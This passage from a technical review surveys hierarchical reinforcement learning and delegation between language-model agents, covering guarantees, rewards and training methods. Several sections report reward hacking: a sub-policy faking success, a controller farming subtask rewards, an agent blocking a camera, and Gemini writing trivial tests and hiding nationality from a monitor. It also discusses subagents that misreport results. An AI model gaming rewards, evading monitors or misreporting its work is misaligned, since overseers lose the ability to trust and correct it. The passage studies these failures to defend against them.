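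Another repair sends the agent through a different region when the direct path is blocked. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies a repaired specification also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec can't make a task easier by dropping one of its requirements.

In one example of a mismatched hand-off, a simulated robot arm had to reach a red region and then a green one, with an invisible wall in the way. The arm could continue to the green region from only some parts of the red one. AutoSpec learned a boundary separating those parts from the rest.

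On a task with 100 rooms, the repairs raised DiRL's success rate from near zero to about 60%, which is still far from reliable. AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with a method that spread its training across all the subtasks at once, some subtasks never succeeded, so AutoSpec could not repair them. AutoSpec can also miss a bad starting state that never appears in its samples.

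Narrowing a region can improve the guarantee but make the robot succeed less often. In the parking example before retraining, the worst-case bound for both steps is 1 × 0.80 = 0.80. Counting only good angles as success for cross-room raises the bound to 0.95 × 0.999 = 0.949. But if the robot gives up whenever it parks badly, its actual success rate falls from 0.989 to 0.949, because open-door would have worked from most of those positions. A designer could avoid this loss by adding an option that backs up and parks again.

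### Parts that run at the same time

The product bound applies to sub-policies that take turns. Sub-policies that run at the same time, as with several robots in a building or one robot that drives while moving its arm, need a different argument. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives each component a contract that states what it assumes about its neighbours and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

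Contracts like these can become circular. Suppose every traffic light in a city is guaranteed to keep its queue short as long as the neighbouring queues are short. If every queue is long, no guarantee has been violated, but the city is jammed. For a safety rule, induction solves this problem. All the queues must be short at the start, and each light must keep its queue short for one more step whenever its neighbours' queues are short now.

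Kazemi and colleagues extend this to probabilities and to goals that a component must eventually reach. They train each component as if it were playing a game against its neighbours, which may do anything their own contracts allow. The component's local guarantee is its success rate against the worst behaviour those contracts permit. Multiplying the local guarantees gives a lower bound on the whole system's success rate.

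The method was tested on two agents swapping places in a small grid, 16 heated rooms in a ring, and nine traffic lights. Each traffic light had to keep its queue to 20 cars or fewer for 100 steps, and its policy observed only whether each neighbouring queue was below 10, between 10 and 20, or above 20. Because the components were identical, one trained policy could serve them all. The guaranteed probability that the whole system succeeds still shrinks as components are added, so 16 rooms with a local guarantee of 0.99 give only 0.851. The model also assumes that chance events affect each component independently, so the guarantee does not cover a power cut that stops several heaters at once unless the designer includes the power supply in the model.

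### Faults with a shared cause

A common-cause failure is a single fault that affects several components. The product bound for a chain still holds under such a fault if each sub-policy's success probability already allows for it. But engineers usually measure those probabilities while everything is working. If dirt on the camera lowers every sub-policy's success rate from 0.99 to 0.90, the bound for ten calls falls from 0.904 to 0.349.

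Shared causes of failure weaken a backup even more. Suppose open-door and a backup method each fail about 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of deliveries. If half of each one's failures come from the same camera fault, both fail in about 0.5% of deliveries, 50 times as often. A backup with its own sensor, like the bumper switch for glass doors, would keep most of the expected benefit.

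Lutz and colleagues studied how a single change in the world affects several guarantees. Their robot crosses a nine-room warehouse using a chain of certified sub-policies. Someone spills water in one room, and nobody knows how the robot will move there. VeRecycle recalculates each guarantee without training anything new. If m is the lowest value of the certificate C in the affected room, the new guarantee is

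ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m)

The robot enters the room with probability at most 1/m, so the formula counts every such visit as a failure. This lowered one sub-policy's guarantee from 0.88 to 0.70, even though its route didn't pass through the wet room. If m is below 1, the formula gives no guarantee for any sub-policy.

The spill blocked the original route, but another route still had a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.34. Averaged over repeated experiments, the guarantee for the whole trip was 0.44 when the affected room was away from the destination and 0.24 when it was next to it. A change in a neighboring room weakened the certificates for both ways into the final room, so the alternative route gave less protection. A much slower method that improved the old certificates raised the 0.24 to 0.40. Much of the loss therefore came from weak proofs, and the robot may have been safer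 than the guarantee indicated.

Sub-policies that share a neural network have a common cause of failure, because retraining one can change the others. Neary and colleagues gave each sub-policy its own policy network, so they could retrain one and keep their estimates for the rest. With a shared network, the engineer has to test every sub-policy again after each update, so testing the parts separately saves much less work.

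## Overseeing sub-policies through the rewards they are given

A sub-policy's reward shapes what it learns, whereas tests and proofs check it after it has learned. In many hierarchies, this reward comes from the level above. Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that this arrangement could make an agent easier for people to supervise.

### Judging a few decisions at the top

The argument starts from the time and effort that good judgement takes. The designer of an office-cleaning robot may want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so designers use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to hide the dirt.

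Delegation could let people train a hierarchy of agents with a few careful judgements, because they would need to judge only the results at the top. The top-level agent makes a small number of abstract decisions, each covering a long stretch of time. It may be able to learn from very infrequent rewards, because it doesn't have to learn how to carry out its decisions. It hands each decision to a sub-agent and gives it a synthetic reward for completing the job correctly. The sub-agent receives that reward often, even if the top level rarely receives any, and it can delegate in the same way to agents below it.

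Suppose a person needs five minutes to evaluate one delivery carefully. Evaluating 200 deliveries takes about 17 hours and covers 1,000 of the controller's decisions. If the open-door sub-policy needs 100,000 practice attempts, evaluating them at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, but a door sensor can score them automatically.

The weak point of this kind of oversight is how the controller measures what its sub-policies do. Amodei and colleagues note in a footnote that sub-policies may take actions that don't serve the controller's real goals, just as the controller's actions may not serve the human's. Delegation therefore repeats the human's oversight problem at every level, with the controller as the supervisor, and the controller may well be worse at supervising than a human.

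Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much human effort a hierarchy could save. Their expert first checks whether the whole task succeeded. If it failed, the expert names the right subtask at each decision point, then reviews the run in order until the first wrong choice or failed subtask, and supplies correct low-level actions only for a subtask that failed. If a delivery has five subtasks of 240 commands each and the third fails, the expert makes one overall check, names five subtasks, makes three pass-or-fail checks and labels 240 actions, for a total of 249 judgements. Checking the result and then labelling every command would take 1,201. In a maze and in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the method needed far fewer labels than standard imitation learning.

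The procedure also attributes the failure to one component, but it assumes that the whole task succeeds whenever the controller chooses every subtask correctly and every subtask passes. Le and colleagues suggest checking only the final state of a subtask. Open-door could then pass with the door open but the arm still stretched out, and the expert would blame cross-room for getting stuck. A final-state check also misses any damage done along the way.

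### Rewarding obedience

The idea that each level sets the reward for the level below goes back to feudal reinforcement learning. Under reward hiding, one of Dayan and Hinton's two rules for it, a sub-manager earns its reward by obeying its orders, even mistaken ones. If it disobeys, it gets nothing, even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's own goal.

Under information hiding, each level receives only the information it needs. A sub-manager doesn't receive the order given to its manager, and the level above the manager doesn't receive details of how the manager carried out that order. The manager does need information about when its own orders have been satisfied and what penalties were incurred in carrying them out.

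These rules do quite well at confining the changes after a fault to the component responsible, as the learning test requires. Suppose the controller sends cross-room to the wrong office. Cross-room gets there and earns its full reward, so its driving doesn't change, while the controller bears the loss. If cross-room stalls on the way, it loses its reward and the controller's values don't change, because in Dayan and Hinton's system a manager learns only from runs in which every level below it did as instructed. Taken strictly, this last rule would also stop a controller from learning that an order is impossible.

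The same rules also lead a sub-policy to carry out bad orders. If the controller keeps sending cross-room to the top of the stairs, cross-room earns its reward on arrival and gets better at going there. It can't detect the mistake, because it isn't given the information that the parcel's destination is on the same floor. Dayan and Hinton noticed a milder version of this problem, in which a sub-manager could do better by bypassing its manager if it had the order from two levels up. But if every sub-manager had that information, each would face a problem as large as the whole task. To stop cross-room from carrying out some orders, a designer therefore has to build in a separate limit, such as a barrier function near the stairs.

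Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed reward hiding. Their manager is a neural network that sets a direction in a space of states it has learned for itself. The worker, a second network, earns a reward for moving that way, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. The worker also keeps the task reward, so it maximises

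R + αRᴵ

where R is the return from the task, Rᴵ is the return from following the manager and α sets the weight of obedience. Suppose a bad order would cost 1 in task reward and earn 1 for obedience, and ignoring it would earn 0 for both. With α at 0.5, obeying is worth −0.5 and the worker learns to ignore the order. With α at 2, obeying is worth 1 and the worker learns to follow it. A low α therefore gives some protection against a bad manager, but it makes failures harder to attribute, because the manager may have given a bad order or the worker may have ignored a good one.

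The agent did much better than a flat one on tasks that required memory or long-term credit assignment, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) later tested an agent called Director, whose worker was trained with and without the task reward. The worker learned a wide range of tasks from goal rewards alone. On standard benchmarks, adding the task reward at half the weight brought Director level with a strong flat agent, so hiding that reward from the worker had reduced performance somewhat. Designers still hide it. In *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the low level learns only from its distance to the subgoal and the high level from the task reward.

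### Earning the reward without doing the task

The main objection to supervising through synthetic rewards is that a sub-policy can earn one without doing its job. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In one, the reward is flawed, and the designer has to change which behavior earns it. In the other, the reward is reasonable, but the environment contains a loophole that the designer has to close. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task. A hierarchy gives designers more chances to make this mistake, since every sub-policy may have its own reward.

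Suppose open-door earns 10 when the robot's rangefinder detects clear space ahead, and loses 1 for each one-second step. Opening a door takes five steps and works 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3. Turning to face along the corridor takes two steps and always produces a clear reading, for a reward of 10 − 2 = 8, so training teaches open-door to turn away from the door.

The log now shows open-door succeeding every time and cross-room failing right after it, because cross-room starts in front of a shut door, facing the wrong way. An engineer who trusts the log will retrain cross-room. A controller that learns from real deliveries will eventually stop choosing open-door, which limits the damage, but the log will still show open-door succeeding every time it ran.

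The controller may instead learn to exploit the fault. Suppose the designer tries to speed up learning by giving the controller a reward of 1 for each completed subtask and 10 for each delivery. A real delivery that takes two minutes and five subtasks brings a reward of 15. Calling the faulty open-door every two seconds brings 60 in the same time. Both levels' scores rise while no parcels arrive, so the oversight argument works only if the controller's reward depends on real deliveries.

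Kimi K2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provides a documented case of a controller's reward inviting this kind of behaviour. Its controller, the orchestrator, can create sub-agents that work in parallel. According to Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the orchestrator's reward in training was

λ₁ × (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

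The first term discouraged the orchestrator from doing everything itself. But the orchestrator could also earn that term through "spurious parallelism", creating many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The developers added the second term to prevent this, and reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. An orchestrator could presumably earn the second term by handing out trivial subtasks, so removing both terms was probably the more dependable protection. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the public materials don't give enough detail to reproduce the training, so outsiders can't easily test how much each measure helped.

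Hafner and colleagues found a similar loophole at the lower level. Director represents states and goals as vectors of 1,024 numbers, and ordinary cosine similarity compares only their directions. This encourages the worker to stay near the origin, where a tiny movement can point it towards any goal. They fixed this by dividing both vectors by the length of the longer one. If the goal has length 10 and the state has length 0.1 in the same direction, ordinary cosine similarity gives the full reward of 1, while the corrected version gives 0.01.

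Physical distance can mislead in a similar way. A robot pressed against a wall may be half a metre from a desk on the other side and earn almost the full reward for reaching it. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) measures distance in a learned space where places that are hard to reach from each other are far apart. It also rewards the controller for choosing subgoals close to the robot in that space. If that bonus were too large, a controller could collect it by choosing the robot's current position as the subgoal.

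Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, since one trick is less likely to satisfy all of them. The reward for open-door, for example, could require turning the handle as well as producing a clear reading. They warn that some bad behaviour may still score well on every measure, much as one camera fault can disable both a sub-policy and its backup.

### Approving steps before seeing the outcome

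Some reward hacks take several steps, each of which looks harmless by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method that removes the incentive for such hacks. MONA doesn't require a hierarchy, but it shares the feudal idea that an agent's reward should depend more on its supervisor's judgement than on how the larger task turns out.

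Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise r + γV(s′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. MONA replaces γV(s′) with an approval score rᴬ, so the agent maximises r + rᴬ. An overseer bases this score on its own prediction of how useful the action will be. Rewards that arrive later can't make an earlier action more attractive unless the overseer expects that action to help.

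In the Camera Dropbox experiment, an agent on a small grid earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The run ended when a camera detected a box going in. The designers wanted the agent to deliver one box, but it could block the camera and deliver two. If delivering one box takes 5 steps and blocking the camera to deliver two takes 15, the agent earns 0.95 for the first and 1.85 for the second. Ordinary training credits the higher total to the move that blocks the camera. Under MONA, that move earns only −0.01 plus the overseer's approval, and the overseer has no reason to approve it.

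The other two experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured score was high while its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured score but better code.

In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality rarely applied a penalty. The model's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers changed only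 the stated nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change had little effect on it. The summary is much like a hand-off, in which the first step prepares a state for the second to exploit.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts until after the game. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

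The approval must also not depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen model completed each loan decision, the agent learned to pass nationality to that model. A robot's designer could make the same mistake by approving each option according to how the rest of the delivery went in a simulator.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval scores with scores from a trained classifier. The first two rows below come from the original experiment's released data:

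| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. It comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and the agent failed at nearly everything, so it had little opportunity to cheat.

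MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as hard-coding the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps short enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. This is a problem for hierarchical agents because, if a designer applies MONA to the controller, each step is a whole option. An overseer who approves "open the door" approves up to thirty seconds of motor commands. The open-door option, trained separately in the ordinary way, could still learn to turn away from the door.

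### Whether people can read the orders

An overseer has to understand an order to judge it. If the order has a clear name, the overseer can object before the robot carries it out. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that hierarchy could provide an "interpretable interface" for this. They add that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour people can interpret, and that abstraction can hide important details.

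The orders in FeUdal Networks are directions in a learned space, which people can't interpret directly. To interpret them, Vezhnevets and colleagues looked for the later state in each run that best matched each direction. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the matches clustered at useful waypoints. An engineer can use this method to investigate a failure but not to predict one, because it requires the states that came after the order.

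The goals Director gives its worker are also lists of numbers, but its world model can turn them into pictures before the worker acts. In a maze, the pictures showed a purple wall, then the target object, then the wall behind it. In a survival game, they showed more wood and stone in the agent's inventory, and a cave to hide in at night. Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use these pictures to audit failures and sometimes to intervene.

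However, the pictures can omit parts of the goal. When Director controlled a walking figure, the pictures showed it leaning forward with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues think the underlying goal probably also specified a high speed, which a still image can't show. If a delivery robot's goal were shown as a picture of a doorway, the picture would look equally harmless whether the order was to stop there or to pass through at full speed.

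There are also too many pictures to check. Director sets a new goal every eight steps, and its maze robot takes 50 steps a second, so a one-minute run contains 375 goals. That is fewer than the 3,000 motor commands in the same run, but far more than the handful of decisions that the oversight argument assumes. Named skills that last many seconds suit that argument much better, but a name shows only which skill the controller selected. The log would be easy to read, but it would show "Open-door: succeeded" each time the robot turned to face the corridor. To detect the fault, an engineer would need separate evidence, such as footage from a camera pointed at the door.

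## Delegation between language-model agents

When one language model delegates to another, it writes its instructions in ordinary sentences, which people can read. But a sentence is less precise than an option, because it doesn't define the states where a sub-policy may start or guarantee that the sub-policy will ever stop.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to add up last month's invoices and email the total to an accountant. The controller, or orchestrator, starts one subagent to read the invoices and another to write and send the email. Each subagent is a sub-policy, implemented as a language model with its own instruction and tools.

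### An instruction as an option

Text generation already fits the definition of an MDP. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token (a word or part of a word). The run ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. For agents that use tools, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) treats each complete response as one action, after which the environment returns a result. In one set of software tasks that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 of these turns and 131,000 tokens.

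An instruction to a subagent covers many turns, so it adds a third time scale. It has a rough counterpart for each part of an option:

| Part of an option | Counterpart in a language-model agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation set | Conditions the instruction takes for granted | Nothing checks them before the subagent starts |
| Policy | The model, given its instruction | The model may misread the instruction |
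| Available actions | Tool permissions | A permission may be broader than the job needs |
| Termination condition | The subagent's final report | The report may come too early or never |
| State at the hand-off | The report, plus any changes to files or accounts | The report may be wrong or incomplete |

Tool permissions are the closest match to a subtask's restricted set of actions. If the invoice reader has read-only access to one folder and no email tool, it can't send anything, just as Dietterich's navigation subtask can't put down a passenger. Software outside the model enforces this limit, so it holds even if the model misunderstands its instruction. However, a permission to run any program rules out very little. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, recommend permissions that name the allowed operations as well as the tool, such as read-only access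 to certain rows of a database.

The initiation set has no such counterpart. The instruction "Add up the invoices in this folder" gives the right total only if the folder holds every invoice and they all use one currency. Ordinary software could check that the folder exists, but listing every other condition would be hard. The subagent might object if something looks wrong, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that language models may be reluctant to challenge or refuse a request because of sycophancy and a bias towards following instructions. They add that a more capable orchestrator may wrongly assume that its subagent can do the job.

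Stopping is also less certain than in an option, where β gives a probability of stopping in every state. A subagent usually decides for itself when to report. A maximum length ends only a single response, and the subagent can then start another, so the surrounding software also needs to limit turns or total time. Even then, a program the subagent started in the background can keep running.

One advantage of a report over β is that the subagent can explain whether it finished, ran out of time or failed, while β returns control without a reason. But the explanation may be false. If the invoice reader reports a total for all 40 invoices when it could open only 37, the orchestrator will pass on the wrong figure, and the email subagent will send it without making a mistake itself.

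### Credit for turns and subgoals

Many training methods for language models give every token in a run the same credit for the final result. Zhang points out that a wrong tool call at turn 3 then receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

Zhang credits ArCHer with pioneering hierarchical training for multi-turn language agents in early 2024. ArCHer's critic estimates the value of whole turns, and its actor uses those estimates to learn which tokens to produce within each turn. If the critic gives the tool call at turn 3 a low value, training makes that call less likely without penalising the rest of the run. But ArCHer's high-level decisions last only one turn, so it has no equivalent of a subgoal that the agent pursues over several turns.

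*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds such subgoals. At each turn, a single language model writes whether to keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal, then an action. To clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, it might keep the subgoal "find a cup" for four turns before switching to "clean the cup". Peng and colleagues base the method on the options framework, but the model can write any subgoal in any state, so the method has no fixed list of options and no initiation sets.

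Their algorithm calculates a separate training signal for each decision. It uses two value estimates, both from one critic network. V_high(s) is the expected return if the agent chooses a new subgoal in state s, and V_low(s, o) is the expected return if it continues with subgoal o. In their simplest one-step form, the signals for the subgoal and the action are

subgoal: R + γᵏ V_high(s′) − V_high(s)

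action: r + γ V_low(s′, o) − V_low(s, o)

In the first line, R is the discounted reward earned over the k turns that the subgoal lasts, and s′ is the state where it ends. In the second line, s′ is the state one turn later. For the last action under each subgoal, V_high(s′) replaces V_low(s′, o), which links the two levels. The full method also adds later differences, with less weight on more distant ones.

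Suppose γ is 1 and there is no reward until the whole task is done. V_high is 0.60 when the agent chooses "find a cup" and 0.75 once it has the cup, so the subgoal gets a signal of +0.15. While searching, the agent opens an empty drawer, which lowers V_low from 0.62 to 0.58, so that action gets a signal of −0.04. The agent can therefore learn to avoid the drawer without learning that looking for a cup was a mistake.

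The signal for switching is

(q − β) × [V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)]

where q is 1 if the agent switched and 0 if it kept its subgoal, and β is the probability it gave to switching. If a new subgoal is worth 0.8, the old one is worth 0.5 and β is 0.2, switching gets a signal of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and keeping gets −0.2 × 0.3 = −0.06. Both make the agent more likely to switch in that state next time. This is the same comparison that option-critic uses to train its termination conditions, and it depends just as much on accurate values.

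Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks. PPO, the flat method it builds on, reached 82.8% and 68.7%. GiGPO, a flat method that also assigns credit to individual steps, reached 90.8% and 75.2%. HiPER passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO took about 140.

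Some of this gain came simply from having the model write down a subgoal. Peng and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, using flat methods with and without the hierarchical prompt. Its success rates on ALFWorld were:

| Training | Ordinary prompt | Hierarchical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
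| HiPER | Not applicable | 95.3% |

The prompt alone accounts for 13.1 of the 27.1 points that separate HiPER from ordinary PPO. HiPER's separate signals added 4.2 points over GiGPO with the same prompt, not much more than the variation between training runs.

The separate signals help contain errors by making them easier to attribute, and the written subgoals give an engineer a readable log. But a single network produces the subgoals, the switches and the actions, so correcting how the agent opens drawers can change how it chooses subgoals, as one would expect from Chang and colleagues' work on shared weights.

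### Judging the plan and its execution separately

HiPER's agent can change its subgoal at any turn. In *HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the planner instead writes the complete list of subgoals before the executor acts. The executor works through the list and produces a special marker to signal that a subgoal is complete. If it reaches a step limit without producing the marker, the run ends with a penalty.

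HiMAC needs no critic. It samples a group of attempts and compares each one with the group's average:

advantage = (return − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each round of training has two phases:

1. The planner writes several plans for one task. The executor carries out each plan once, always choosing its most likely action. The update then makes the text of the more successful plans more likely.
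2. The executor attempts the best of those plans several times, with some randomness. The update makes the actions from the more successful attempts more likely.

Suppose the planner writes eight plans and two succeed, for a return of 1 each. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful plans get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The executor then tries one of the successful plans eight times and fails twice. The two failures get −1.73 and the six successes get +0.58. All of the executor's attempts use the same plan, so the plan can't explain why some fail and others succeed.

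The first phase separates the levels less well. An excellent plan gets a low score if the executor can't yet carry it out. This pushes the planner towards plans the current executor can carry out, which is useful for training, but a low score can reflect a fault in either level. Both levels also use the same weights, so an update to the planner can change the executor, even though Jin and colleagues describe the executor as frozen during this phase.

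They tested HiMAC on ALFWorld, WebShop and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They also removed parts of the system one at a time, with these success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full HiMAC | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Executor trains on a randomly chosen plan | 89.7% | 81.5% |
| Fixed number of steps for each subgoal | 88.2% | 79.8% |
| Both levels updated at once | 85.3% | 74.8% |
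| Flat GRPO, no hierarchy | 77.6% | 66.1% |

With a 7-billion-parameter vision model, HiMAC solved 87.5% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 83.9% for flat GRPO. The size of HiMAC's lead on ALFWorld depends on the baseline, since GiGPO reached 90.8% without a hierarchy, only 1.3 points below HiMAC. On WebShop, HiMAC led GiGPO by about nine points.

Alternating updates between the levels worked clearly better than updating both at once, probably because it reduces the non-stationarity between them. Fixing the number of steps made termination predictable, but the executor sometimes ran out of steps in the middle of a subgoal and at other times had steps left over in which to do something wrong. A designer who wants a guaranteed stop would do better to keep the learned marker and set a generous limit as a backup, as HiMAC does.

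### What passes from one subtask to the next

An agent that rereads its whole history at every turn gets slower as the task goes on, and the important details become harder to find. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu et al., 2026) replaces the history with a short progress summary, which the model rewrites after every action. The low level receives only the current subtask, the latest observation and this summary. When a subtask ends, the high level receives that subtask's final summary, the task instruction, the list of completed subtasks and the new observation.

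The planner, the executor and the summariser share one set of weights. The model first learns to imitate expert runs that another language model has annotated with subtasks and summaries. It then trains with reinforcement learning on recorded runs, using a separate critic for each role. Because each recorded step includes its summary, the critics can learn from single steps without the preceding history.

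With Mistral-7B, the method succeeded on 97.0% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 74.8% for GLIDER, an earlier hierarchical method. It was slower than an ordinary agent on the first step (1.8 seconds vs. 1.3) but faster by the fortieth (1.6 vs. 1.9). Removing the summaries, the hierarchy or the reinforcement learning lowered performance on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments.

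Each step passes the next a summary instead of the full history, so an error in the summary can persist. If the invoice reader's summary omits the three files it couldn't open, later steps have no record of them unless another observation reveals the problem. With the full history, the agent could check earlier observations. To trace the error, an engineer would need a copy of the original observations, even though the agent no longer uses them.

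Each time the low-level policy chooses an action, it also decides whether the subtask is over. Zhen and colleagues acknowledge that it may end the subtask too early or too late. Such mistakes also distort the critics' value estimates, which can leave the planner and the executor poorly coordinated.

### Keeping subgoals for the right length of time

Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, found that HiPER could drift towards the collapse seen in option-critic. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the trained agent dropped a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of all turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. It also sometimes kept a subgoal for too long. By the end of one training run, only 1.6% of the agent's output still followed the required format, so the software could rarely read the agent's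 decision to keep or switch its subgoal. An option's β can't fail this way because it is a number rather than text.

The STAC method adds two small penalties to the signal for keeping or switching subgoals and leaves every other signal unchanged. The agent loses 0.1 if it switches after only one turn, and 0.1 if it keeps a subgoal that has already lasted eight turns or more. The limit is eight because a run allows 50 turns and a solved ALFWorld task had about 5.6 subgoals on average, or roughly nine turns for each.

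Suppose switching has a signal of +0.05. Training makes the switch slightly more likely if the subgoal is three turns old, but if it is one turn old, the penalty lowers the signal to −0.05 and training makes the switch less likely. With a stronger signal of +0.80, the penalty lowers it only to +0.70, so training still makes the switch more likely. The deliberation cost of Harb and colleagues is similar, but it discourages only switching.

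The best results from each training run averaged:

| Method, 0.6-billion-parameter model | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (flat) | 37.5% | 44.7% |
| GiGPO (flat) | 59.1% | 51.3% |
| HiPER | 83.3% | 61.4% |
| STAC | 91.4% | 69.3% |

STAC cut the share of turns with a premature switch to 7% on ALFWorld, and subgoals there lasted about four turns on average. The improvement in success is less certain because it comes from three training runs, and the 95% interval for the ALFWorld gain is 0.2 to 16.0 percentage points. A penalty of 0.4 reduced premature switches further, to 2%, but success fell to 87.5%.

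Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues warn that overly strict penalties could keep an agent from replanning quickly when it has good reason to, and that their method doesn't replace safety constraints. For example, if the email subagent discovers after one turn that it has the wrong address, it should change course immediately. The eight-turn limit is also only a preference the agent learns, so a designer still needs a separate limit to guarantee that the agent stops.

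### Training only the orchestrator

The methods described so far train both levels. For Kimi K2.5, Kimi Team used reinforcement learning to train only the orchestrator and kept its subagents frozen. The orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents over as many as 1,500 coordinated steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* cites materials for the successor, K2.6, that give higher limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. The survey found no other public industrial system whose developers explicitly report training its orchestrator this way.

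One reason for freezing the subagents is credit assignment. Prompting Guide, a website about language-model techniques, points out that a correct final answer doesn't mean every subagent performed well. Suppose five subagents look up a company's revenue. Four find the right figure, the fifth invents one, and the orchestrator goes with the majority. Rewarding all five for the correct answer would encourage the fifth to invent figures again. If the orchestrator had instead picked the invented figure, training would have penalised the four subagents that found the right one. With the subagents frozen, the reward changes only the orchestrator, which might learn to check important figures with several subagents.

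Freezing also makes training more stable and satisfies one of the tests for error containment, because a bad run can't make the subagents worse. But it doesn't identify the subagent that invented the figure or fix the fault. The orchestrator may learn to work around that fault, so engineers who later replace the subagent should also retest the orchestrator.

The orchestrator can still learn to delegate badly. Kimi Team calls one common failure "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on a single agent even though it could run many in parallel. The reward for creating subagents counters this failure early in training, while the reward for finished subtasks discourages the orchestrator from creating useless subagents.

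Kimi Team also uses a measure called critical steps, which the survey describes as a way to tell real parallel progress from padding. As with the critical path in a building project, only the slowest of several simultaneous jobs delays completion. If three subagents working in parallel take 10, 10 and 40 steps, the orchestrator waits for 40. Dividing the same work evenly would cut the wait to 20 steps, but adding five idle subagents would not shorten it.

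*SwarmBench* (2026) found a similar distinction when it compared models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes time savings to better organisation, with less waiting and less repeated work. Running fewer subagents should also make oversight easier, because a person who spends one minute on each subagent's instructions needs 100 minutes to read them for 100 subagents.

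Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *History Matters*, also train delegation on top of fixed agents, mainly to save money. In one version, a strong, expensive agent can do a task itself or pass it down a chain of cheaper ones, and its reward is the value of the result minus the cost. Suppose success is worth 10. If the strong agent succeeds 99% of the time at a cost of 4, its average reward is 9.9 − 4 = 5.9. If a cheap agent succeeds 95% of the time at a cost of 1, the average is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. Delegating earns more reward, although it makes failure five times as likely. If each failure also did 100 worth of damage, the averages would be 4.9 and 3.5, and the strong agent should keep the task. An orchestrator trained to save money will therefore account for safety only if the reward includes the damage. Lu and colleagues also assume that every agent knows the others' abilities accurately,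 whereas a real orchestrator would have to estimate them.

### Handling failed delegations

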